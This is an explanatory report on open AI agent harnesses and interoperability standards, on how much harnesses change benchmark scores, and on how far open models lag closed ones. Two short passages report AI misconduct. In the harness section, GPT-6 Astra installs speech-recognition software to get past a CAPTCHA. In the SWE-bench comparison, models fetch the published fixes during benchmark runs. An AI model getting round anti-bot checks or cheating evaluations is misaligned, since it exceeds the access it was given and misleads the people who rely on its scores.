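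The foundation followed in July. OpenClaw's announcement describes it as a non-profit that has its first full-time staff and is committed to keeping the MIT licence. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. He also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on shared improvements. OpenAI is a major donor and helps supply the project with computing for models. The University of Michigan gives more money than any other donor.

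The foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral among the laboratories, but OpenAI employs the person who decides what goes into the code. The MIT licence gives users firmer protection, because if the project began to serve OpenAI's interests, anyone could copy the published version and develop it independently.

Large companies already build on OpenClaw. Microsoft announced Scout, a set of always-on agents for businesses that uses OpenClaw's technology, and says it contributes changes back to the project. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw, Nvidia's open Nemotron models and a protected environment with one command. Tencent released products that connect OpenClaw to WeChat.

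The foundation claims that 4.5 million new "claws" start every week. It does not define a claw, and one person can start many, so the figure is not a count of users. By autumn the project had a team of ten and an Android companion app, according to Mint's *OpenClaw creator turns to X after app review delay*. Steinberger now uses the closed Dots as his personal agent, and told trend in November that it had warned him of a calendar clash that morning.

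### How long the closed versions took

Several closed products now do what OpenClaw does. The table measures how long after OpenClaw's first commit each appeared.

| Closed product | Release | Time after first commit | Connection to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026 | 7 weeks | Probably independent |
| Claude Code Channels | 20 March 2026 | Almost 4 months | The press saw it as a reply |
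| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | 7½ months | Possible, but OpenAI's agents are older |
| Muse | 8 September 2026 | 9½ months | Strong |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | 10 months | Strong, through Steinberger |
| Claude Duet | 21 October 2026 | Almost 11 months | Unclear |

Counting from the first commit gives the longest possible delay, because few people knew of OpenClaw until about the end of January. From then, Channels took about seven weeks, Muse about seven months and Dots about eight months.

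The evidence that a company copied OpenClaw is strongest for Meta. On 5 May The Information reported that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw under the internal name Hatch. Meta released Muse, its personal agent, four months later. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* says Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as long in development, so Meta may have wanted a personal agent before it had OpenClaw to copy.

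The evidence that OpenClaw influenced OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, four months before Steinberger wrote any of OpenClaw, so its work on agents that operate a computer began independently. ChatGPT Work added tasks that run on a schedule or when an event occurs (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*). These resemble OpenClaw's wake-ups, but software has long used timers, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Dots came out more than seven months after OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents, but it also came out three weeks after Muse, and *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) presents it as an answer to Meta.

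Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that works with files on the user's computer, appeared before OpenClaw was famous. Channels lets a developer message Claude Code from Telegram or Discord and get a reply when the work is finished. Techzine's *Anthropic builds OpenClaw rival* says this was the feature that had made OpenClaw a hit. The gu-log blog is the only source for the dates of Cowork and Channels.

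Companies can match a feature within weeks if it needs only a new connection to an existing harness. Muse and Dots took longer, and they required a virtual computer for every user. OpenClaw avoids this requirement by running on machines its users already own. Many copies of OpenClaw ran on the closed companies' models, so those companies were catching up on packaging rather than on the models themselves.

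### Hermes Agent and DeepSeek Harness

Nous Research, a company that also trains open models, publishes Hermes Agent under the MIT licence. Like OpenClaw, it has a gateway to chat apps, scheduled jobs and stored memory. It adds a way to learn from its own work. After a complex task, the agent writes down the method as a reusable skill, and prompts periodically remind it to tidy its memory. It can also search old sessions and summarise what it finds. This should save it from solving the same problem twice, but the accumulated notes sit in a folder outside version control. Agents-OSS warns that they need occasional pruning. Otherwise, a mistaken lesson could affect later runs without anyone noticing.

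DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for its open-weight models, released DeepSeek Harness on 13 August 2026, together with the finished version of its V4 Pro model. It was working on agents before OpenClaw existed. NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Preps AI Agent For End-2025 To Rival OpenAI* reported in September 2025 that the company was building a model to carry out tasks with little direction and hoped to release it that year. The harness was first used as a testing tool inside the company, according to AI Central's newsletter *The Dark Horse Platform*, which notes that DeepSeek credited one of the harness's modes for test scores published in July.

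Earlier frameworks fixed some part of the design, whether the chain, the graph or the crew. DeepSeek Harness has a small core that only loads plugins and manages their dependencies on one another. The model, tools, session memory, user interface and agent loop are all plugins. Developers can replace any of them by editing a configuration file, without changing the harness's source code, so DeepSeek Harness can run on a competitor's model.

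It also keeps an append-only log of everything the model sees, including its instructions, its reasoning and the result of every tool call. A developer can replay a run or branch off from the middle of it, which makes it easier to tell a fault in the harness from a mistake by the model.

DeepSeek Harness has four modes. Standard supplies the full set of tools. Code lets the model write a program that makes several rounds of tool calls. Minimal leaves only a command line and a file editor, so that testers can compare models with little help from the software around them. Creator is for building and testing plugins. DeepSeek still labels it a developer preview, and InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness* warns that updates may break existing plugins.

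DeepSeek has developed Harness quickly. In October, version 0.2 added desktop applications for macOS and Windows, scheduled tasks and a plugin manager that works without the command line, according to kv.by's *DeepSeek выпустила десктопную версию Harness*. On 31 October, the same team published an open prototype called Super-agent, which watches developers' group chats and suggests fixes without being asked, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

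The harness and its default model are both open, a combination that Codex CLI users have to set up themselves. China's National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, offers both for download and rents out machines to run them, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek V4 Pro official version, Harness go live*. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most individuals who want to use it must pay someone to run it.

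That helps to explain why a laboratory would give its harness away. DeepSeek counted 1.54 million users on 4 November, up from about 271,000 a day in late September, according to Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026). The count includes only people whose harness called DeepSeek's paid service, not those who ran it on other machines or with another company's model. DeepSeek also publishes instructions for connecting its models to Claude Code and Codex, so it can sell processing to developers who prefer a rival's harness.

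## How do tools and skills move from one agent to another?

To read a company's customer records or post in its chat channel, a new harness needs a connector to each service. It also needs instructions about how its users work. Shared standards let developers write connectors and instructions once and reuse them in many agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Two file formats, Agent Skills and AGENTS.md, carry instructions. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the non-profit Linux Foundation, now looks after all four.

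### One tool call through MCP

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in late 2024, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools in the standard format. The harness contains a matching program, the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, illustrates the exchange between client and server with a weather service.

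1. The client sends the server a request for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a description of each tool. The entry for get_weather explains in a sentence what the tool does and specifies that it needs a location, given as text.
3. The harness puts the descriptions in the model's prompt. If the user wants to know the weather in New York, the model requests get_weather with "New York" as the location, and the client sends that request to the server.
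4. The server returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The harness adds it to the conversation, and the model writes its reply.

Claude Code runs the same loop when it fixes a bug, but here the tool can run on another company's computer. Because the model works from the tools' descriptions, an agent can use tools created after the agent was released.

If a call fails because the model requested a flight on a past date, the server returns an explanation, and the model can try again with a later date. A server can also reply that it needs input from the user before it continues. Supabase, which hosts databases, wants to use this feature to get the user's confirmation before a query deletes data.

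Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol required client and server to exchange introductory messages before the first call. The server could then issue a session number that tied the client to one machine. The version published on 28 July dropped both steps. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity, so any of a company's machines can answer it, according to the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a job takes several calls, the server can give the model a reference, such as a shopping basket number, to include in later calls.

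### Why a standard saves work

Suppose 10 agents each need to use 100 tools. Without a standard, developers write a separate connector for every pair, up to 10 × 100 = 1,000. With MCP, each agent needs one client and each tool needs one server, so 10 + 100 = 110 adapters are enough. Both totals are usually lower in practice, because not every agent needs every tool and one server can offer several tools.

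The saving depends on having many agents as well as many tools. A single agent with 100 tools would need 100 connectors without the standard and 101 adapters with it. But an eleventh agent would need only one client instead of 100 new connectors. This helps small open projects most, since a large company could write the 100 connectors itself.

The standard also makes everyone depend on its maintainers, because a change to the protocol can affect every adapter at once. The July version broke compatibility with parts of the previous one, and developers who had used the previous version's experimental feature for long tasks had to rewrite that code. The official software kits still support the older version, which made the change less disruptive. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, and they plan to release a new version every six months.

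### Agents that delegate to other agents

A2A is for work that another agent has to plan and carry out over time, whereas a tool carries out one request. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that companies had been writing custom code for each pair of agents that needed to work together. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the number of connectors also grows quickly.

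Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of an agent working for a restaurant manager who urgently needs ingredients. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's inventory and A2A to get prices and delivery terms from the suppliers' agents. Other protocols cover the checkout and payment.

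The card does not have to reveal the model or the harness, so an open agent can delegate work to a closed one. The open agent can use the closed agent's ability but does not get a copy of it, and the owner can withdraw the service at any time. The same is true of a tool on a company's MCP server.

Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside apps. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported the standard. The Agentic AI Foundation gave much the same figure in August. These figures do not measure how many tasks agents delegate through A2A.

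### Know-how in files

People can copy skill files and project instruction files from one agent to another. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, examples and scripts for one kind of task. A skill for a monthly sales report might contain the steps, a finished example and a script that adds up the figures. Anthropic released Agent Skills, a common format for these folders, in December 2025. OpenAI supports skills too. The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades Responses API with features built specifically for long-running AI agents* describes them as bundles that the agent loads only when it needs them, so long instructions do not fill every prompt.

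AGENTS.md, which OpenAI contributed to the foundation, is simpler. It is a text file that developers keep with a project's code. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it can tell a coding agent where the relevant code is, which commands to run and which files need special handling. Any harness that reads the format can follow the same file, so a team that switches from a closed coding agent to an open one does not have to rewrite its instructions. By December 2025, 40,000 open-source projects used the format, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025).

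A skill file can be easy to copy and still fail to work in another agent. If its script needs a particular program, the skill is of little use in a harness that cannot run that program. Scripts also make it risky to install a stranger's skill, because doing so can mean running the stranger's code.

### How much developers use MCP

As of July 2026, the main MCP software kits had close to 500 million downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day as the project's figure, gives more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. The number of developers or agents can't be inferred from either figure, because automated systems often download the same package again each time they build a program.

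Tool calls are a better measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls through OpenAI in August were 98 times their January level, though the multiple may be so large partly because the January number was small. Atlassian, which sells project management software, reports that within six months of general release its own server had more than a million monthly users and over five million tool calls each working day, or roughly five calls a day per monthly user.

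All of these counts come from organisations with an interest in MCP's success. They are good evidence of heavy use but weak evidence that the standard caused it, because models and agents improved over the same months.

By April 2026, four months after Anthropic released its skill format, OpenAI's Agents SDK supported skills along with MCP and AGENTS.md, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show a form or dashboard inside the conversation, spread faster. SerpApi, which sells access to search data, says that Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together and that it worked in Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's VS Code editor and the open agent goose on its first day.

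Meta and OpenAI took months to release their own always-on assistants after OpenClaw became famous. An open agent supported MCP Apps as soon as the closed products did. But a form inside a chat is much easier to add than a virtual computer for every user, and the two largest suppliers had agreed on the design of MCP Apps in advance.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding members at the "platinum" level, which costs $350,000: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four months later, the foundation had 188 member organisations, according to its *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*.

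On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added four projects, which brought the total to ten.

| Project | Joined | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | December 2025 | Connects agents to tools and data |
| AGENTS.md | December 2025 | Gives coding agents a project's instructions |
| goose | December 2025 | Runs an open agent |
| agentgateway | June 2026 | Routes and controls traffic among agents, tools and models |
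| A2A | August 2026 | Lets agents delegate tasks to one another |
| Agent Router | Between August and October 2026 | Gives developers one connection to many models and tools |
| Agent Skills, from Anthropic | October 2026 | Packages know-how for reuse |
| Open Responses, from OpenAI | October 2026 | Sets a common format for requests to models |
| OpenEnv, from Hugging Face | October 2026 | Makes it easier to switch between systems for training agents |
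| OpenSandbox, from Alibaba | October 2026 | Manages sandboxes and connects the agents in them to outside applications |

Open Responses could matter most for open models. Each model supplier has its own interface, so changing suppliers often means rewriting code. With a common format, developers could switch other harnesses to an open model with few changes, as they already can with Codex CLI. OpenAI modelled the format on its own interface, as Deutscher notes, so other companies' customers can also move to OpenAI more easily.

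The foundation's purpose is to keep any one company from controlling the standards. Its Technical Committee, which has one representative from each of the eight platinum members, sets requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Anthropic therefore cannot redirect MCP on its own, but eight large American companies strongly influence which standards join the foundation.

### What the standards leave undone

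An agent still needs permission to use a service, even when the two share a format. According to the MCP maintainers, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, which establishes what a client may do. The 110 adapters in the example may therefore take far more work than their number suggests. The July version tightened the rules on credentials. Anthropic now lets an administrator authorise a connector once for a whole organisation. A person who changes agents will still usually have to grant the new one access to each service.

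The standard also leaves approval rules to each product. The MCP specification says there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards that word marks a recommendation, so a product can skip the prompt and still follow the protocol. The same payment tool could wait for approval in Claude Duet and run without it in another agent. Companies can also lose track of which connections exist and what agents can reach through them. According to the foundation's blog, MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, had to bring this "MCP sprawl" under control.

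Using MCP doesn't make a tool good, either. The blog also reports that when people complain that MCP wastes tokens, the units of text that models process, the engineer James Ward asks to see their tools. If an agent needs 100 customer records and its only tool fetches one at a time, it must make 100 calls, each of which could fail. A tool that fetched all the records at once would need only one call.

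Having too many tools also causes problems. Their descriptions take up space in the prompt, and Nordic APIs mentions reports that MCP increases context window use. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may have two tools named "search". The MCP specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart.

Companies can adopt MCP and still favour their own agents. The specification lets a server show different tools to different callers, depending on their permissions. A software company could offer outside agents only a few tools while its own agent uses private connectors to do more. Download and call counts would not show this, because restricted servers add to them too.

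Products also influence which tools people find. Anthropic's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, although more than 10,000 existed in December 2025. Developers have to submit their servers to be listed, so a tool that works with Claude may still be hard for an ordinary Claude user to find.

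## How much does the software around a model add to it?

Anyone can copy a harness, connect it to shared tools and give it a folder of skills. The more an agent's performance comes from the harness rather than the model, the more ability spreads this way.

Almost any harness adds a great deal to a model, which cannot open a file or run a test on its own. But plain harnesses are easy to get. The open mini-SWE-agent, for example, gives the model a command line and no other tool. For a forecast, it is more useful to know how much an elaborate harness adds over a plain one when the model stays the same.

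### What a harness can do for a model

A harness can give a model tools, such as a browser to look up facts it never learned and a command line to run the code it writes.

The software around a model, called a harness, also controls what the model sees at each step. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness on 169 bug-fixing tasks, with prompts limited to 20,480 tokens. One setting supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent fully solved 43 tasks with the first setting and 72 with the second.

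Another job of the harness is to return errors in a form the model can use. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes two runs in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. Both times, it wrote a script that left the image editor waiting for input. One harness, PI, sets no time limit on commands, so that run hung until the 40-minute deadline. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then traced the timeout to its script, which never closed the editor, found that the finished image already existed, and passed the task.

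A harness can also push a model to continue when it stops early. In one task, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there. Another, openJiuwen, sent a stock message telling the model to carry on. After the second such message, Astra installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and finished the task. That run scored higher, although a company might prefer an agent that stops and asks.

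Checking helps if the check is sound. openJiuwen prompts the model to review every requirement before it finishes, but Li and colleagues found no matched pair of runs in which this review decided the outcome. In one task, Kimi had to build a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared one frame of its output with a different frame from its own model, found no differences, and repeated the faulty comparison when prompted to check again. The grader found 123 wrong pixels.

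Finally, a harness can have the model make several attempts and keep the best. In METR's Triframe, several copies of the model propose the next action, other copies rate the proposals, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated one.

Models trained to act as agents may need less of this help because they do more of it themselves. Li and colleagues examined 192 moments at which an agent received a sign of failure, and in 180 of them the model started the response without a prompt from the harness. Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of the commands it runs in PI, so PI's lack of a limit has little effect on it. Astra got its best scores in PI on two of three benchmarks. Kimi, which often sends malformed tool calls, got its best scores in openJiuwen on all three.

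### The 2023 estimate of gains without retraining

Researchers tried to measure such gains before agents worked well. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run and sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that structures the model's work, including agent harnesses), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training.

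To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". This is the factor by which training computing would have to increase to improve the score as much as the technique does. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the computing.

Davidson and colleagues' agent example is LATS, a harness that explores many possible solutions to a problem, tests them and continues from the promising ones. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. They estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, so they judged the gain from LATS equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much computing per problem.

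Most of the techniques they studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. When a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. They inferred that many more people could improve a leading model than could afford to train one. This is an early form of the argument that agent software speeds the spread of autonomous systems.

These numbers alone are not enough to support that argument. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments, and several of the largest gains came from training the model further, which a harness does not do. They also warned that the measure works poorly for agents, because an unaided model cannot browse the web however much computing goes into its training. They suggested comparing two agent designs instead, but there was little data for that in 2023.

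### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gap between two harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, without instructions, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

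| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third.

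OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on the same two features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so they had not been trained for these conditions. OpenAI was testing its own settings, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding.

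The adapter let Astra keep what it had already worked out, but gave it no strategy for the games. Developers can switch on the same features in any harness that calls OpenAI's models through the company's current interface, so an open harness can get the same gain, as long as its users pay for the closed model.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a new model look better than it is. Many reports set Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison and says the outlet had made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the newer model brought a large gain even without the adapter.

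ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Forecasts of what people can do with agents should use the adapter's figure, since customers can use those features.

### Swapping harnesses on coding tasks

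The results for coding are different. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They also reran many combinations with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. They blocked internet access after finding that, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

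On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness, the software around the model, changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as running the same harness a second time. Swapping the model changed 26%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average over four models, even though Claude Code sends about twenty times as much fixed text with each request.

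The exceptions depended on the model. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

METR reached a similar conclusion about the time horizon. Many people suspected that its figures were too low because it usually tests models in its own simple harnesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and reading the result, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling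 the token allowance for Claude Code barely changed its result.

A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues the opposite, that much of the improvement programmers felt during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex and that METR missed it by not testing models inside them. METR had tested both, but the programmers' impression may still be right. Commercial harnesses are mostly designed for people who check on the work and answer questions, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end its runs by offering further help when there was no user to reply. A harness can therefore make an agent much more useful to someone working with it without letting it finish longer tasks alone.

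Longer work doesn't necessarily favour elaborate harnesses either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 chains of coding requests, with each request building on the last. It ran four models in Codex CLI, OpenHands and PI, and none of these harnesses gave any model a higher pass rate than mini-SWE-agent did. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harness settings on 36 long tasks in AI research. The three models ranked in the same order in every setting, and their best scores from three attempts barely changed. Their average scores varied more between settings, so the harness mainly affected how consistent the agents were.

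Li and colleagues found much larger differences. They combined five models with four harnesses, and also tested Codex and Claude Code with their makers' own models. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands but 30% in PI. GPT-6 Astra rose from 49% in OpenHands to 60% in PI, so which model scored higher depended on the harness. They ran each task once, which makes the smaller gaps unreliable. Chance is a less likely explanation for Claude's drop of 17 tasks, since Liu and Han's reruns changed a score by at most about three tasks out of 45.

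### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. SWE-bench problems fit in a prompt, come with existing code and give the agent tests to run. In a game without instructions, the agent depends on memory, and a command-line job that runs for hours gives a harness more chances to hang or cut the agent off. Outside programming, *BankerToolBench* (2026) tried three open harnesses on investment-banking work and found that the choice of harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time.

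Some harnesses are also designed for a particular benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. For three benchmarks, they compared their own generalist harness with a specialised one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of research papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the leaderboard's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 68% of the software tasks in the specialised harness and 34% in the generalist one.

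That gap shows how much a weak harness can hold back a good model. It overstates what someone gains by downloading a general-purpose agent, since part of the specialised harness's lead comes from being built for a known kind of task. In a more extreme case, Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness supplied with a customer-service benchmark had real test questions among its worked examples, and they discarded its results. Scores also depend on how the harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

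Training can tie a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han report other researchers' finding that models given further training on one harness's records scored up to 29 points lower in another, while models without that training varied far less. But a company's own harness is not always the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for Astra.

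Harnesses also differ in token use and cost, which scores alone don't show. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to forty times. A more expensive harness may not solve more tasks. Astra solved 60% of Li and colleagues' command-line tasks in PI at $4.66 each, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. With LATS, however, the gain came from the extra computing.

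Chance accounts for some of the rest. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found that the same model's scores typically spanned 15.6 points across harnesses. When the same harness and model were entered on different dates, their scores typically spanned 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, one combination solved 198, 277 and 314 problems in three entries, probably because its developers kept changing the harness.

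### When the harness matters

The harness matters most when it removes an obstacle that was stopping the model. The clearest cases are a prompt too small for the task, reasoning lost between steps, a command that never returns, and a reply cut off halfway. Fixing one of these can add tens of points, and the fix is usually simple enough for any open project to copy. A missing tool is a similar obstacle, because reasoning can't replace access to a file or website that the task requires.

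Once a harness has these basics, further engineering adds much less on coding tasks. Liu and Han cite research finding that 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model and nearly doubled token use. In their own test, Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old version of Claude Code as in the current one. Better models make a larger difference. According to the agent design survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), mini-SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

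A good harness helps weaker models more. In the same survey, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scores between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. Li and colleagues cite a separate benchmark on which weaker models were also more sensitive to the choice of harness. Lewis's results suggest that people who run small open models on their own computers, often with little room in the prompt, are the most likely to benefit.

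For the spread of agents, this means that a free, competent harness can give users most of what a model can do, and such harnesses already exist. Another free harness may make agents cheaper, easier to use or better suited to a particular model, but it will seldom let the same model finish much harder work unless the older software was limiting it.

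## How far do open models trail closed ones at agent work?

Good harnesses are already free, so the spread of capable agents depends heavily on how soon open models match closed ones. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag between two and seven months. It appears to be longer on tests that developers cannot practise for and on long tasks that an agent must finish alone.

### What each estimate measures

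Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it used the index to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. On average, the open models were four months behind. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

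The average lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap widely, so this rule can treat them as equal. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

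The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skill at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, the largest gap AISI found.

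Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, based on a composite leaderboard called AI World, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a score that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

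*How far behind are open models*, an essay by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, reports the longest lags. It sets score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

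| Estimate by | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 with the strict test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trends in METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | December 2026 | AI World leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |
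| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 17 separate benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

### Why the answers range from two months to ten

Training a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar tasks, can raise its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models do this more aggressively, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that labs cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and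 that Chinese models slipped slightly on the new tests.

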